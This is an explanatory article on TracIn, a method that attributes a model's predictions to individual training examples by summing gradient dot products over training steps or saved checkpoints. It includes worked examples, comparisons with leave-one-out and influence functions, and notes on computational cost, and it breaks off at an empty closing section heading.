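# TracIn: attributing predictions to training data by summing gradient dot products over checkpoints

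## What training-data attribution asks and what TracIn measures

Training-data attribution is the study of how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. An attribution method takes one prediction and scores every training example by how much it helped or hurt that prediction. Engineers use the scores to find bad labels and to work out why a model fails on a particular input. The scores also matter in arguments over copyright and over how to pay the people whose data went into a model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) mentions both these uses and the technical ones.

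TracIn is a method of this kind for models that learn by gradient descent, the procedure used to train almost all neural networks. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracking Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it in February 2020 as "TrackIn". The four authors, Garima Pruthi, Frederick Liu, Satyen Kale and Mukund Sundararajan, worked at Google (the first version lists Pruthi by given name only). By the time the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2020, one of the field's main conferences, "Tracking" in the title had become "Tracing" and the method was spelled "TracIn". The paper opens with the example of models that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and learn from images that ophthalmologists have labelled. Ophthalmologists make mistakes and sometimes disagree, so anyone who wants to improve such a model needs a way to find the labels that hurt it.

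The nearest predecessor to TracIn, *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019), came a year earlier. It also retraces a training run step by step, but does so to estimate how the final model would differ if the run had skipped an example. TracIn is simpler, which has helped it spread. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which applies attribution to reinforcement learning, builds on TracIn because it is simple, takes fairly little compute and is already widely used.

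### The parts of a training run

*TracIn* (Liu and Pruthi, 2021), a blog post for a wider audience, uses the example of a photograph containing a zucchini and a seatbelt, which an image classifier should label "zucchini". The goal is to find which training photographs helped the model get this label right and which hindered it.

The classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which together form a vector $w$. Even the small network that Garima and colleagues trained to classify handwritten digits had 240,000 parameters.

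An example $z$ is an input together with its label. The *loss* $\ell(w, z)$ is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ does on that example. On the zucchini photograph, the loss falls as the model's score for "zucchini" rises.

The *gradient* $\nabla \ell(w, z)$ has one entry for each parameter in $w$. The entry is the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Moving the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient therefore lowers the loss on $z$.

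*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) repeats that move, often many thousands of times. It starts from random parameters $w_0$, takes a training example $z_t$ at step $t$, and makes the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_t).$$

The engineer chooses the *learning rate* $\eta_t$, a small positive number that sets how far the parameters move for a gradient of a given size. The update depends only on the loss on $z_t$, but it can also change the loss on other examples, such as the zucchini photograph, and TracIn measures those side effects.

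Real training runs usually compute each step from the average gradient of a *minibatch*, a group of examples, rather than from a single example. An *epoch* is one full pass through the training set. Garima and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images, for 270 epochs using minibatches of 1,000. That comes to 50 steps per epoch and 13,500 steps in all, with each image used in 270 of them. Large language models, as Wang and colleagues point out, often train for just one epoch, so a given piece of text is used in only one step.

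A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved at one moment of the run. Engineers routinely save checkpoints, for instance so they can resume after a crash. The practical version of TracIn uses these copies because hardly anyone keeps the parameters from all 13,500 steps.

### Two questions about one example

Let $z$ be a training example and $z'$ the *test example*, whose loss we want to explain. Despite its name, the test example can be any example, including one from the training data.

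One way to ask about $z$ is to imagine it gone. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, phrase the question as "what would happen if we did not have this training point". The literal way to answer is to delete $z$, retrain, and compare. The result is the *leave-one-out effect*:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, z') = \ell(w_{-z}, z') - \ell(w_T, z'),$$

where $w_T$ are the final parameters of the original run and $w_{-z}$ those of a model that trained on everything except $z$. A positive value means that the test loss is higher without $z$, so $z$ was helping. (Wang and colleagues subtract the other way round, and their signs flip accordingly.)

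In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trace leave-one-out influence back to regression diagnostics of the early 1980s and say it is simple enough for a layperson to follow. But it takes a great deal of compute. Scoring a training set of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs even if training is deterministic, and neural network training mostly isn't. Two runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or visit the examples in a different order. The effect of deleting one image out of 50,000 can easily be smaller than that variation. Estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many. *Influence functions*, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to modern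 machine learning, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining, using the gradients and the curvature of the loss at the final parameters.

TracIn starts from a different question, and leaves the training set alone. In the run that actually took place, how far did the loss on $z'$ move at the steps that used $z$? With one example per step, the answer is

$$\sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big].$$

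Each bracket is the test loss before a step minus the test loss after it, so a drop counts as positive. For the zucchini photograph, this means recording the loss on that photograph before and after every step that uses a given training image, then adding up the differences. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the result as a decomposition of the whole change in test loss, from the random starting model to the trained one, into contributions from individual training examples.

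Hammoudeh and Lowd call TracIn's perspective "orthogonal" to that of the other methods in their survey. The others define influence through changes to the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks how the parameters change during training. In their comparison of seven methods, Hammoudeh and Lowd mark influence functions as estimating the leave-one-out effect and leave that entry blank for TracIn.

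### Proponents, opponents and self-influence

A training example with a positive TracIn score is a *proponent* of the test example, and one with a negative score is an *opponent*. Koh and Liang had used the terms "helpful" and "harmful". Garima and colleagues wanted more neutral words because the test example may be mislabeled, and a training example that lowers the loss on a wrong label isn't helpful in the ordinary sense.

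In the zucchini case, other pictures of zucchinis are proponents and pictures labeled "seatbelt" are opponents. Less obviously, a picture labeled "sunglasses" is also a proponent. It has a seatbelt in it, and Liu and Pruthi think it taught the model that a picture with a visible seatbelt can have another label. So a proponent can differ from the test example in both its label and what it shows. Whether a picture is a proponent or an opponent also depends on the test example. The seatbelt pictures that are opponents here could well be proponents for a photograph whose correct label is "seatbelt".

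Opponents can be more informative than proponents. Liu and Pruthi studied a model that interprets requests to the Google Assistant and found that the top opponent of "disable my alarm" was "disable my timer". Both requests were made while an alarm was active. They concluded that users often mix up the two words. One query is thin evidence for that, but an engineer could check it.

*Self-influence* is an example's score on its own loss, with $z' = z$. Most examples resemble many others in the training set, and steps on those others lower their loss before the model trains on them directly. Steps on other examples do little to lower the loss of a rare or mislabelled example, so its loss and gradient stay large, and the reduction comes mostly from steps on the example itself. High self-influence can therefore help find mislabelled data, and it can also point to memorisation. In a model of Californian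 house prices, Garima and colleagues found the highest self-influence among houses in densely populated areas, where they considered memorisation reasonable, and low values in sparsely populated areas, where it would have hurt the model.

Hammoudeh and Lowd use "memorisation" to mean an example's influence on itself, whatever the definition of influence. Readers of this literature have to check which of the two questions the word refers to.

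### Where the answers part

The two questions can have different answers even for a model with one parameter. Let $w$ start at 0 and let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. The training set contains two identical examples, A and B, and the test example is identical to them. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the distance between $w$ and 1.

The step on A takes $w$ to 0.5 and cuts the test loss from 0.5 to 0.125. The step on B takes $w$ to 0.75 and cuts the loss to about 0.031. Crediting each example with the loss reduction from its step gives A a score of 0.375 and B about 0.094, a quarter as much. If either example is deleted and the model is retrained, it takes a single step to $w = 0.5$ and ends with a loss of 0.125, about 0.094 higher than before. Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B the same score.

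More training widens the disagreement. After many epochs $w$ reaches 1 whether the training set holds one copy or two, so the leave-one-out effect of each copy falls to zero. Summing the loss changes step by step still divides the full drop of 0.5 between them, 0.4 to A and 0.1 to B. Both results are correct, because A did lower the loss during training, and B would have lowered it if A had been removed.

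Similarly, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in large models, the step-by-step TracIn scores of identical training examples can differ by up to several orders of magnitude, because the copies rarely appear in the same minibatch. Wang and colleagues note that influence functions give the copies equal scores regardless of when they appeared in training.

Researchers measure how much two methods disagree over a whole training set by correlating their scores. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. *Spearman correlation* applies the same calculation to ranks instead of raw scores, so it depends only on how each method orders the examples. *Kendall's tau* also compares orderings, and is based on the number of pairs of examples that both methods rank in the same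 order minus the number they rank in opposite orders.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such disagreements come from approximation error or from methods measuring different quantities. They used a model that needs no approximation, a logistic regression on FashionMNIST (a dataset of small clothing images) with a loss that has exactly one minimum. Starting from that minimum, they computed how the loss on a test image changes after one gradient step on a given training image. They also computed how it changes when the model is re-optimised after that training image gains a tiny amount of extra weight, which is the quantity influence functions describe. The two rankings of the training images, compared using Kendall's tau, were nearly uncorrelated. Taking five gradient steps instead of one barely changed the ranking, so the disagreement was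 between taking a few steps and re-optimising fully.

This comparison only approximates one between TracIn and leave-one-out. A TracIn score adds up steps from the whole of training, most of them far from the minimum, and the second quantity measures the effect of a small change in an example's weight, whereas leave-one-out removes the example. In the same experiments, removing examples and adding weight to them also produced rankings that diverged. But the comparison shows that a one-step effect and a re-optimised effect can order the same training data in almost unrelated ways, even without approximation error. A low correlation between TracIn scores and retraining results is therefore hard to interpret by itself, because the scores may be poor estimates of the retraining effect or decent estimates of something else. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should compare a score with a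 reference that measures the same effect before they count a disagreement as an error.

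## From one gradient step to a sum of gradient dot products

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the step-by-step sum in the zucchini example. It defines *ideal TracIn*, written $\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z,z')$, as the total drop in the loss on $z'$ over the steps that used $z$, with one training example per step. People rarely compute it, because they would have to choose the test example $z'$ before training began and measure its loss before and after every step that used $z$. The practical scores approximate this exact quantity.

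### Why the scores add up

Lemma 3.1 of the paper states that the ideal scores of all $n$ training examples sum to the total fall in test loss over the run:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z_i,z') = \ell(w_0,z')-\ell(w_T,z').$$

The proof takes a few lines. Each step uses exactly one example, so going through the examples one by one, and through the steps of each, covers every step of the run once. The left side is therefore

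$$[\ell(w_0,z')-\ell(w_1,z')]+[\ell(w_1,z')-\ell(w_2,z')]+\dots+[\ell(w_{T-1},z')-\ell(w_T,z')].$$

Every loss between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel and only $\ell(w_0,z')$ and $\ell(w_T,z')$ remain. This is called a telescoping sum, and it gives the scores a property called *completeness*.

Completeness gives the scores a unit. If the test loss fell from 2.3 to 0.1 during training, the scores total 2.2, and an example with a score of 0.22 accounts for a tenth of the net fall. (The proponents together can account for more than 2.2, since the opponents subtract from the total.)

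This guarantee is weaker than it looks, though, because the proof never uses the SGD update rule and would work just as well if all the steps were credited to one arbitrary example. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the starting point, that the training set as a whole caused the whole change in loss, as holding "vacuously". Crediting step $t$ to $z_t$ is justified because plain SGD with one example per step moves the parameters only along the gradient of $z_t$. With momentum, part of the movement comes from earlier examples, so the credit would be partly misplaced even though the sum would still telescope.

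Garima and colleagues took the idea from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers the difference between a function's values at two points by adding up its slope along the way. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, had already applied the theorem to training runs. For a loss that depends on many parameters, it reads

$$\ell(w_T)-\ell(w_0)=\int_C \nabla\ell(w)\cdot dw,$$

where $C$ is any path from $w_0$ to $w_T$. Lan and colleagues used it to divide the change in training loss among the parameters. TracIn divides the change in test loss among the training examples, by cutting the path wherever one update ends and the next begins. Real training jumps from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$ instead of moving continuously, but the integral along the straight line between those two points is exactly the change in loss over the step.

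The total is the same for every path between the same two endpoints, but each example's share of it depends on the path. The order in which a run visits its examples therefore affects their scores.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* compares TracIn to Integrated Gradients, a method that explains a prediction by its input features. Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blank or neutral input to the real one, and its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two inputs. In TracIn, the random starting model takes the place of the neutral input. Sundararajan is an author of both methods.

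### From loss changes to dot products

The first-order approximation replaces the two loss measurements at each step with gradients at $w_t$. Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient $\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$. If a step moves the parameters by a small amount $\Delta$, the test loss changes by

$$g_t(z')\cdot\Delta+O(\|\Delta\|^2).$$

The dot product multiplies each parameter's movement by the rate at which the test loss changes with that parameter, then adds up the results. The last term covers the effect of curvature, which is the change in the gradient during the step, and it shrinks with the square of the distance moved.

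Under SGD, $\Delta$ is $-\eta_t\,g_t(z_t)$. Substituting this, dropping the last term and reversing the sign so that a fall in loss counts as positive gives

$$\text{fall in test loss at step } t\;\approx\;\eta_t\,g_t(z_t)\cdot g_t(z').$$

For a given step, halving the learning rate halves the right-hand side and cuts the error to about a quarter. Adding up the steps that used $z$ gives the score

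$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z').$$

Garima and colleagues call this TracIn. The longer name *per-step TracIn* distinguishes it from TracInCP, which evaluates the same dot products only at saved checkpoints. The sum also resembles a kernel (a similarity function for pairs of examples) accumulated along the training path. Only the substituted update is specific to SGD, so for another optimizer, such as Adam, one would substitute that optimizer's update.

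Sign conventions vary between sources. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* defines the ideal score as the loss after a step minus the loss before it, which makes a proponent's score negative. It then reverses the sign for the first-order version.

### Two steps worked by hand

We can check all of this by hand using a model with two parameters. The model predicts $w\cdot x$ for an input $x$ with target $y$, and its loss is $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$. The gradient is the prediction error times the input, $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$. Training starts at $w=(0,0)$ with a learning rate of 0.1, and the test example has $x'=(1,1)$ and $y'=2$. The model initially predicts 0 for the test example, so the test loss is 2.

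Step 1 uses training example A, with $x=(1,0)$ and $y=1$. The prediction is 0, the error is −1 and the gradient is $(-1,0)$, so the parameters move to $(0.1,0)$. The prediction for the test example rises to 0.1, closer to its target of 2, and the test loss falls to $\tfrac12(1.9)^2=1.805$. The gradient of the test loss before the step was $(-2,-2)$, so the first-order score is $0.1\times(-2,-2)\cdot(-1,0)=0.20$.

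Step 2 uses training example B, with $x=(0,1)$ and $y=-1$. The prediction is again 0, which is now too high. The gradient is $(0,1)$, and the parameters move to $(0.1,-0.1)$. The test prediction drops back to 0 and the test loss returns to 2. The test gradient before this step was $(-1.9,-1.9)$, which gives a first-order score of −0.19.

| Step | Parameters | Test loss | Exact change | First-order score |
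|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on A | (0, 0) → (0.1, 0) | 2 → 1.805 | +0.195 | +0.20 |
| 2, on B | (0.1, 0) → (0.1, −0.1) | 1.805 → 2 | −0.195 | −0.19 |
| Sum | | 2 → 2 | 0 | +0.01 |

A is a proponent and B is an opponent. The exact scores add up to 0, as the lemma requires, because the final test loss equals the initial test loss. The first-order scores add up to 0.01.

That gap is the dropped curvature term, $\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, which is the second-order part of the expansion. Here $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters and $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss. In this example every entry of $H$ is 1 and each step moves one parameter by 0.1, so the term is $\tfrac12\times0.1^2=0.005$ per step. Subtracting 0.005 from each first-order score gives +0.195 and −0.195. The match is exact because the loss is quadratic and has no higher-order terms.

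Both errors have the same sign, even though one step lowered the loss and the other raised it. When the test loss curves upward, the first-order score overstates a fall and understates a rise. The errors therefore add up over the run while the loss changes cancel.

The shares depend on the path, so reversing the steps changes them. If B comes first, the test loss rises from 2 to 2.205, and A then brings it back to 2. The model ends with the same parameters, but A's exact score is 0.205 instead of 0.195.

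### What the sign of the dot product means

A dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so one step's score is

$$\eta_t\,\|g_t(z)\|\,\|g_t(z')\|\cos\theta.$$

SGD moves the parameters against the training example's gradient. If that gradient is less than 90° from the test example's gradient, the step also moves the parameters partly against the test gradient and lowers the test loss. If the angle is more than 90°, the step raises the test loss, and at exactly 90° it has no first-order effect. In the worked example, the test gradient is 45° from A's gradient and 135° from B's.

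Per-step self-influence is the learning rate times the squared length of the example's gradient, summed over the steps that used the example. It therefore can't be negative, although ideal self-influence can be if a step is so large that it overshoots and raises the loss on the example it used.

The lengths of the gradients also matter. Garima and colleagues found that examples the model had misclassified, which have high loss and large gradients, were strong proponents or opponents of many test examples. An example may therefore rank near the top of a list because the model does badly on it, rather than because it is closely related to the test example. They filtered misclassified examples out of the lists they inspected for text and for ImageNet photographs.

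The sign is easiest to explain in a single layer, such as the two-parameter model, where the dot product of the gradients equals the product of the two prediction errors times $x\cdot x'$. Since $x\cdot x'=1$ for both A and B, the sign depends only on the errors. The model's predictions are too low for both A and the test example, so correcting one helps the other. Its prediction for B is too high, so the dot product is negative.

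Garima and colleagues use the same factorization to speed up the computation for any fully connected layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. The dot product of two examples' gradients with respect to that matrix is the dot product of their inputs to the layer times the dot product of their gradients at the layer's outputs. If the inputs are orthogonal, the examples have no first-order effect on each other through those weights, however wrong the model is about both.

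This helps explain why the sunglasses photograph was a proponent of the zucchini photograph. In a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the correct label. Suppose a partly trained model gives "seatbelt" a probability of 0.8, and "sunglasses" and "zucchini" 0.1 each, for every photograph in the table.

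| Photograph | seatbelt | sunglasses | zucchini | Dot product with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, labelled "zucchini" | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 | |
| Training, labelled "zucchini" | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 | +1.46 |
| Training, labelled "sunglasses" | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.1 | +0.46 |
| Training, labelled "seatbelt" | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.24 |

With these invented numbers, the sunglasses photograph is a proponent if the inputs to the last layer are similar. A training step on it lowers the output for "seatbelt", and the main error in the test photograph's prediction is that this output is too high. A step on the photograph labelled "seatbelt" raises that output, which makes that photograph an opponent.

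The strongest opponents often look similar to the test example but have a different label. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier on DBPedia, 560,000 short Wikipedia-based texts in 14 categories, and looked up the opponents of an article labelled "OfficeHolder" about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain. After filtering, the top three were all labelled "Artist": a Polish poet who was also a politician, an American pop singer who was also a politician, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. The researchers took this as a sign that the data associate politicians with artists.

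### Sharing one step among a minibatch

With a minibatch $B_t$ of $b$ examples, the parameters move along the average of the examples' gradients:

$$\Delta=-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z\in B_t}g_t(z).$$

Putting this into the first-order expansion turns the approximate fall in test loss into a sum with one term per example. Each example gets its own term as its share, so its score over the whole run is

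$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z').$$

The factor $1/b$ is there only because the update averages the gradients. If the training code adds them up instead, the factor disappears.

Ideal TracIn uses the exact change in loss over a step, which is a single number for the whole batch. Garima and colleagues say there is "no obvious way" to divide it among the examples in the batch. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider splitting it equally but reject this because it gives helpful and harmful examples the same score.

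If A and B from the worked example are in one minibatch at $w=(0,0)$, the parameters move to $(0.05,-0.05)$, but the test prediction stays at 0 and the loss stays at 2. Splitting the change in loss equally gives both examples 0. The first-order shares are +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, which add up to the correct total and also show what the equal split misses, that A's contribution lowers the loss and B's raises it.

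One way to divide the change in loss exactly is to apply the two halves of the update one after the other and record the loss in between. Applying A's half first lowers the loss to 1.90125, so A gets 0.09875 and B gets −0.09875. Applying B's half first raises the loss to 2.10125, so A gets 0.10125 and B gets −0.10125. Both divisions add up to the true change of 0. Neither half came first in the real update, which applied both at once.

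The two answers differ because of the second-order term. Write the movement as $u_A+u_B$, one part from each example. Then

$$\tfrac12(u_A+u_B)^{\top}H(u_A+u_B)=\tfrac12u_A^{\top}Hu_A+\tfrac12u_B^{\top}Hu_B+u_A^{\top}Hu_B,$$

and the last term belongs to both examples. Whoever divides the loss change has to decide who gets it. The first-order term contains no products of this kind, so the question doesn't come up.

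One way to decide comes from cooperative game theory. The *Shapley value* gives each player in a game their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, treat every training step as a game of this sort, with the members of the minibatch as players. The value of a subset is the loss change the step would have produced with only that subset's gradients. Keeping terms up to second order, and with the sign reversed so that proponents are positive, they give example $z$ the share

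$$\eta_t\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_t(z)^{\top}H\sum_{z_j\in B_t}g_t(z_j).$$

(They absorb the $1/b$ into the learning rate.) The second part splits each shared term equally between the two examples. If a minibatch contains many near-copies of $z$, this part is large and lowers each copy's score. For A and B this part is zero, and the Shapley shares are exactly +0.1 and −0.1, halfway between the results of the two orders.

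Dropping the second part leaves per-step TracIn, which is therefore the Shapley value of the first-order game. Wang, Mittal and colleagues call this first-order score "TracIN-Ideal", but Garima and colleagues use that name for the exact loss changes when each step trains on one example.

*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) uses another exact rule. It integrates the gradient along the straight line from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$ and multiplies the result by each part of the update, so that the products add up to the exact loss change. The paper splits the update according to its sources within the optimizer, but the same integral would work for the examples in a minibatch. The resulting shares equal the Shapley values for a quadratic loss but can differ for other losses.

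Wang, Mittal and colleagues argue for the Shapley value because, for a given game, it is the only rule that satisfies four fairness axioms. The scores still depend on the choice of game. In theirs, removing an example removes its gradient and leaves the weights of the other gradients unchanged. Averaging the remaining gradients instead would also be reasonable, and would give different scores.

### How closely the approximation follows the loss

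Garima and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a small network with three hidden layers that classified 97.55% of the test images correctly. For each of 100 random test images, they compared the actual change in loss at every training step with the first-order prediction for that step's minibatch. The Pearson correlation across all steps and images was 0.978, so in this small network the approximation predicted the direction and relative size of the changes fairly well.

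The test compares totals for whole minibatches. It can't confirm that each example's 1/b share is right, because there is no agreed exact share to compare it with.

A high correlation also doesn't establish completeness, because a constant error doesn't affect Pearson correlation. If the first-order score were too high by exactly 0.005 at each of 10,000 steps, the correlation would be 1, but the sum of the scores would be too high by 50.

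Lan and colleagues did check the totals, on small image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They split the loss change by parameter rather than by example, but under plain SGD both sets of first-order terms add up to the same total for a step. In every configuration, the first-order total overstated how far the loss had fallen. The excess ranged from 75% for a fully connected MNIST network trained with Adam to about 4,250% for the same kind of network trained by SGD without momentum, the optimizer TracIn's derivation assumes. Lan and colleagues attribute the consistent overestimate to loss surfaces that mostly curve upward.

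These percentages don't carry over directly to the network that Garima and colleagues tested, because Lan and colleagues measured the loss on the whole training set and chose their own learning rates. Still, their result is a reason to check the sum before reading a per-step score as a literal fraction of the total fall in loss. Using more computation, Lan and colleagues brought the total error below 0.3% in every configuration. They averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step with weights of 1, 4 and 1, and subdivided the step where necessary.

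Results from language models look better per step, but small errors per step can still leave a large error in the total. For GPT-2, Wang, Mittal and colleagues report a relative error generally below 10% per step, and below 4% with the second-order term. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) warns that a first-order split of the loss gives poor guarantees on the error, but reports little difference between first- and second-order values in practice. In the two-step example, each first-order score is off by less than 3%, yet the scores sum to 0.01 when the true total is 0. The same can happen in a long run whose steps alternately raise and lower the loss.

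The MNIST test also covers only one step at a time, starting each comparison from parameters the run had actually reached. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) objects that TracIn adds up the steps as if they were independent, although removing or reweighting one example changes the parameters at which all later steps begin. Even a correlation of 1 on the MNIST test would not address this objection. If the two-step run skips A, the step on B starts from $(0,0)$ and the final test loss is 2.205 instead of 2. Skipping A therefore raises the loss by 0.205, while A's score, computed without approximation, is 0.195.

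## Computing the sum from saved checkpoints or during training

Each term of per-step TracIn pairs a training gradient with a test gradient, both computed at the parameters the model had at that step. Most of those parameters are gone once the run ends. GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, takes up about half a gigabyte, so saving a copy at each of 10,000 steps would take about 5 terabytes. An engineer can approximate the sum afterwards from the few checkpoints the run saved, or change the training code to compute each term while the parameters are still in memory.

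### One term per checkpoint

Garima and colleagues approximate the sum from checkpoints. Their practical score is

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\;g_{t_i}(z)\cdot g_{t_i}(z'),$$

where $w_{t_1},\dots,w_{t_k}$ are the $k$ checkpoints, $g_{t_i}(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at checkpoint $w_{t_i}$, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$.

Three substitutions lead from the per-step sum to this formula:

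- The run visits each training example exactly once between one checkpoint and the next, so the sum has one term per interval.
- The learning rate stays constant within an interval, so $\eta_i$ can stand in for $\eta_t$ without anyone knowing at which step the visit took place.
- The first checkpoint after the visit replaces the parameters at the moment of the visit, which nobody saved.

The first assumption, that training visits each example once between checkpoints, fails even in the paper's own experiments. For the CIFAR-10 network, Garima and colleagues used the checkpoint from every 30th epoch, nine in all. Training visited each image 30 times in each interval, but the formula includes only one visit. It also leaves out the factor $1/b$ for minibatches, which was 1/1,000 in that run. Neither omission affects the ranking of the training images, because both change every score by the same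 factor. But to read the scores as shares of the fall in test loss, one would have to multiply them by 30 and divide them by 1,000, and the total would still be approximate. Garima and colleagues say that only approximate completeness depends on the single-visit assumption, and that TracInCP is useful without it.

Suppose the two-step run from the previous section saved one checkpoint, at the end, where $w=(0.1,-0.1)$. The model there predicts 0.1 for A, whose target is 1, so A's gradient is $(-0.9,0)$. The test gradient is $(-2,-2)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, which gives A a score of $0.1\times1.8=+0.18$. B's gradient is $(0,0.9)$ and its score is −0.18. Both scores have the right sign but are smaller in magnitude than the exact scores, +0.195 and −0.195. This is partly because the checkpoint comes after the step on A, which had already cut A's error from 1 to 0.9. TracInCP measures an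 example's gradient after the model has trained on it, so it tends to understate the effect of examples that the model fits quickly.

### The procedure and its cost

To score $n$ training examples against $m$ test examples, a program does the following at each of the $k$ checkpoints:

1. Load the parameters $w_{t_i}$ into the model.
2. Compute the loss gradient of each test example and keep all $m$ gradients in memory.
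3. Go through the training set. For each example, compute the gradient, take its dot product with every test gradient, multiply by $\eta_i$, and add the results to a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns.

After the last checkpoint, the program sorts each test example's column from the strongest proponents at the top to the strongest opponents at the bottom.

This takes $k(n+m)$ gradient evaluations and $knm$ dot products. For the CIFAR-10 network with nine checkpoints and 100 test images, that is about 451,000 gradients, roughly 3% of the 13.5 million used in training. A language model trained for a single epoch uses each example's gradient only once, so nine checkpoints require nine times as many gradients as training did. Each gradient also takes longer to compute, because ordinary training computes only the sum over a minibatch, not a separate gradient for each example.

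Memory can become the limit before running time does. The gradients of 100 test examples for GPT-2 small take up about 50 gigabytes. A random projection, which multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix with few rows, shrinks the gradients and keeps their dot products correct on average. For their larger models, Garima and colleagues also used only the gradient for the last layer's weights, which ignores an example's effect on the rest of the network.

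If test examples keep arriving, there is no need to go through the training set again for each one. The weighted sum of $k$ dot products equals a single dot product between two longer vectors:

$$v(z)=\big(\sqrt{\eta_1}\,g_{t_1}(z),\;\dots,\;\sqrt{\eta_k}\,g_{t_k}(z)\big),\qquad \mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z')=v(z)\cdot v(z').$$

Garima and colleagues suggest computing these concatenated vectors for the whole training set in advance and loading them into a library for approximate nearest-neighbour search. Processing a new test example then takes $k$ gradient evaluations and one search. Searching with $-v(z')$ finds the opponents.

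Captum, an open-source library for interpreting PyTorch models, has a class for each of these variants. `TracInCP` takes the model, the training set, the checkpoints, and a function that loads a checkpoint and returns its learning rate. `TracInCPFast` uses only the last fully connected layer in the calculation, and `TracInCPFastRandProj` adds random projections and stores the resulting vectors for quick lookup.

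### Scores that ignore the order of the data

The two-step run ends at $(0.1,-0.1)$ whether A or B comes first. TracInCP therefore gives A a score of +0.18 in both cases, although A's exact score is 0.195 if it comes first and 0.205 if it comes second.

The difference is larger for the two identical examples in the one-parameter model, where crediting each step exactly gave the first copy 0.375 and the second 0.094. At the final checkpoint, $w=0.75$, both copies have the same gradient, so TracInCP gives each of them 0.031. Their scores are equal, as they are under leave-one-out. But the scores add up to only 0.063, while the test loss fell by 0.469, because most of the fall happened earlier, when the gradients were larger.

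Garima and colleagues count this insensitivity to order as "an improvement on the idealized definition", since another run would visit the examples in a different order. This argument is good for understanding what a dataset tends to do to models of this kind, but weaker for understanding how one particular model came to behave as it does, because the order is then part of the explanation. TracInCP also doesn't remove the effect of order completely, since in most networks a different order leads to different checkpoints and therefore different scores.

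Training for a single epoch makes the problem worse. If the run uses a document once, nine tenths of the way through, and saves ten evenly spaced checkpoints, TracInCP adds ten terms for that document, most of them from checkpoints saved before the document was used. Wang, Mittal and colleagues also object that TracInCP computes gradients for the whole training set at each checkpoint, not just for the examples in that step's minibatch. They expect that its scores may therefore differ a lot from the per-step sum and depend heavily on which checkpoints the engineer picked.

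### Scores for examples the model never trained on

The TracInCP formula has no term for whether the run used $z$. Garima and colleagues therefore also interpret the score counterfactually, as the approximate effect $z$ would have had if the run had visited it at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, scores for examples outside the training set are meaningful too.

Suppose a new example C is an exact copy of the test example, with $x=(1,1)$ and $y=2$. At $w=(0.1,-0.1)$ its gradient is $(-2,-2)$, and TracInCP gives it a score of $0.1\times8=+0.8$. A step on C from that checkpoint would move the parameters to $(0.3,0.1)$ and lower the test loss from 2 to 1.28, a fall of 0.72. The score is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of one step on C, though slightly too high because it leaves out curvature.

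With several checkpoints, the score adds up several such forecasts, each starting from parameters the run reached without C. It doesn't describe a run that included C from the start. In that run, C would have changed the later checkpoints, and the model would already have partly fit C before the later steps on it.

An engineer could use these scores to choose which new data to add to a training set. They are risky to use for questions about copyright or payment, because C has by far the highest score of the three examples but contributed nothing to the model. A high TracInCP score is not evidence that the developer trained on a document. That claim needs separate evidence, such as training records.

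### Computing the terms during training

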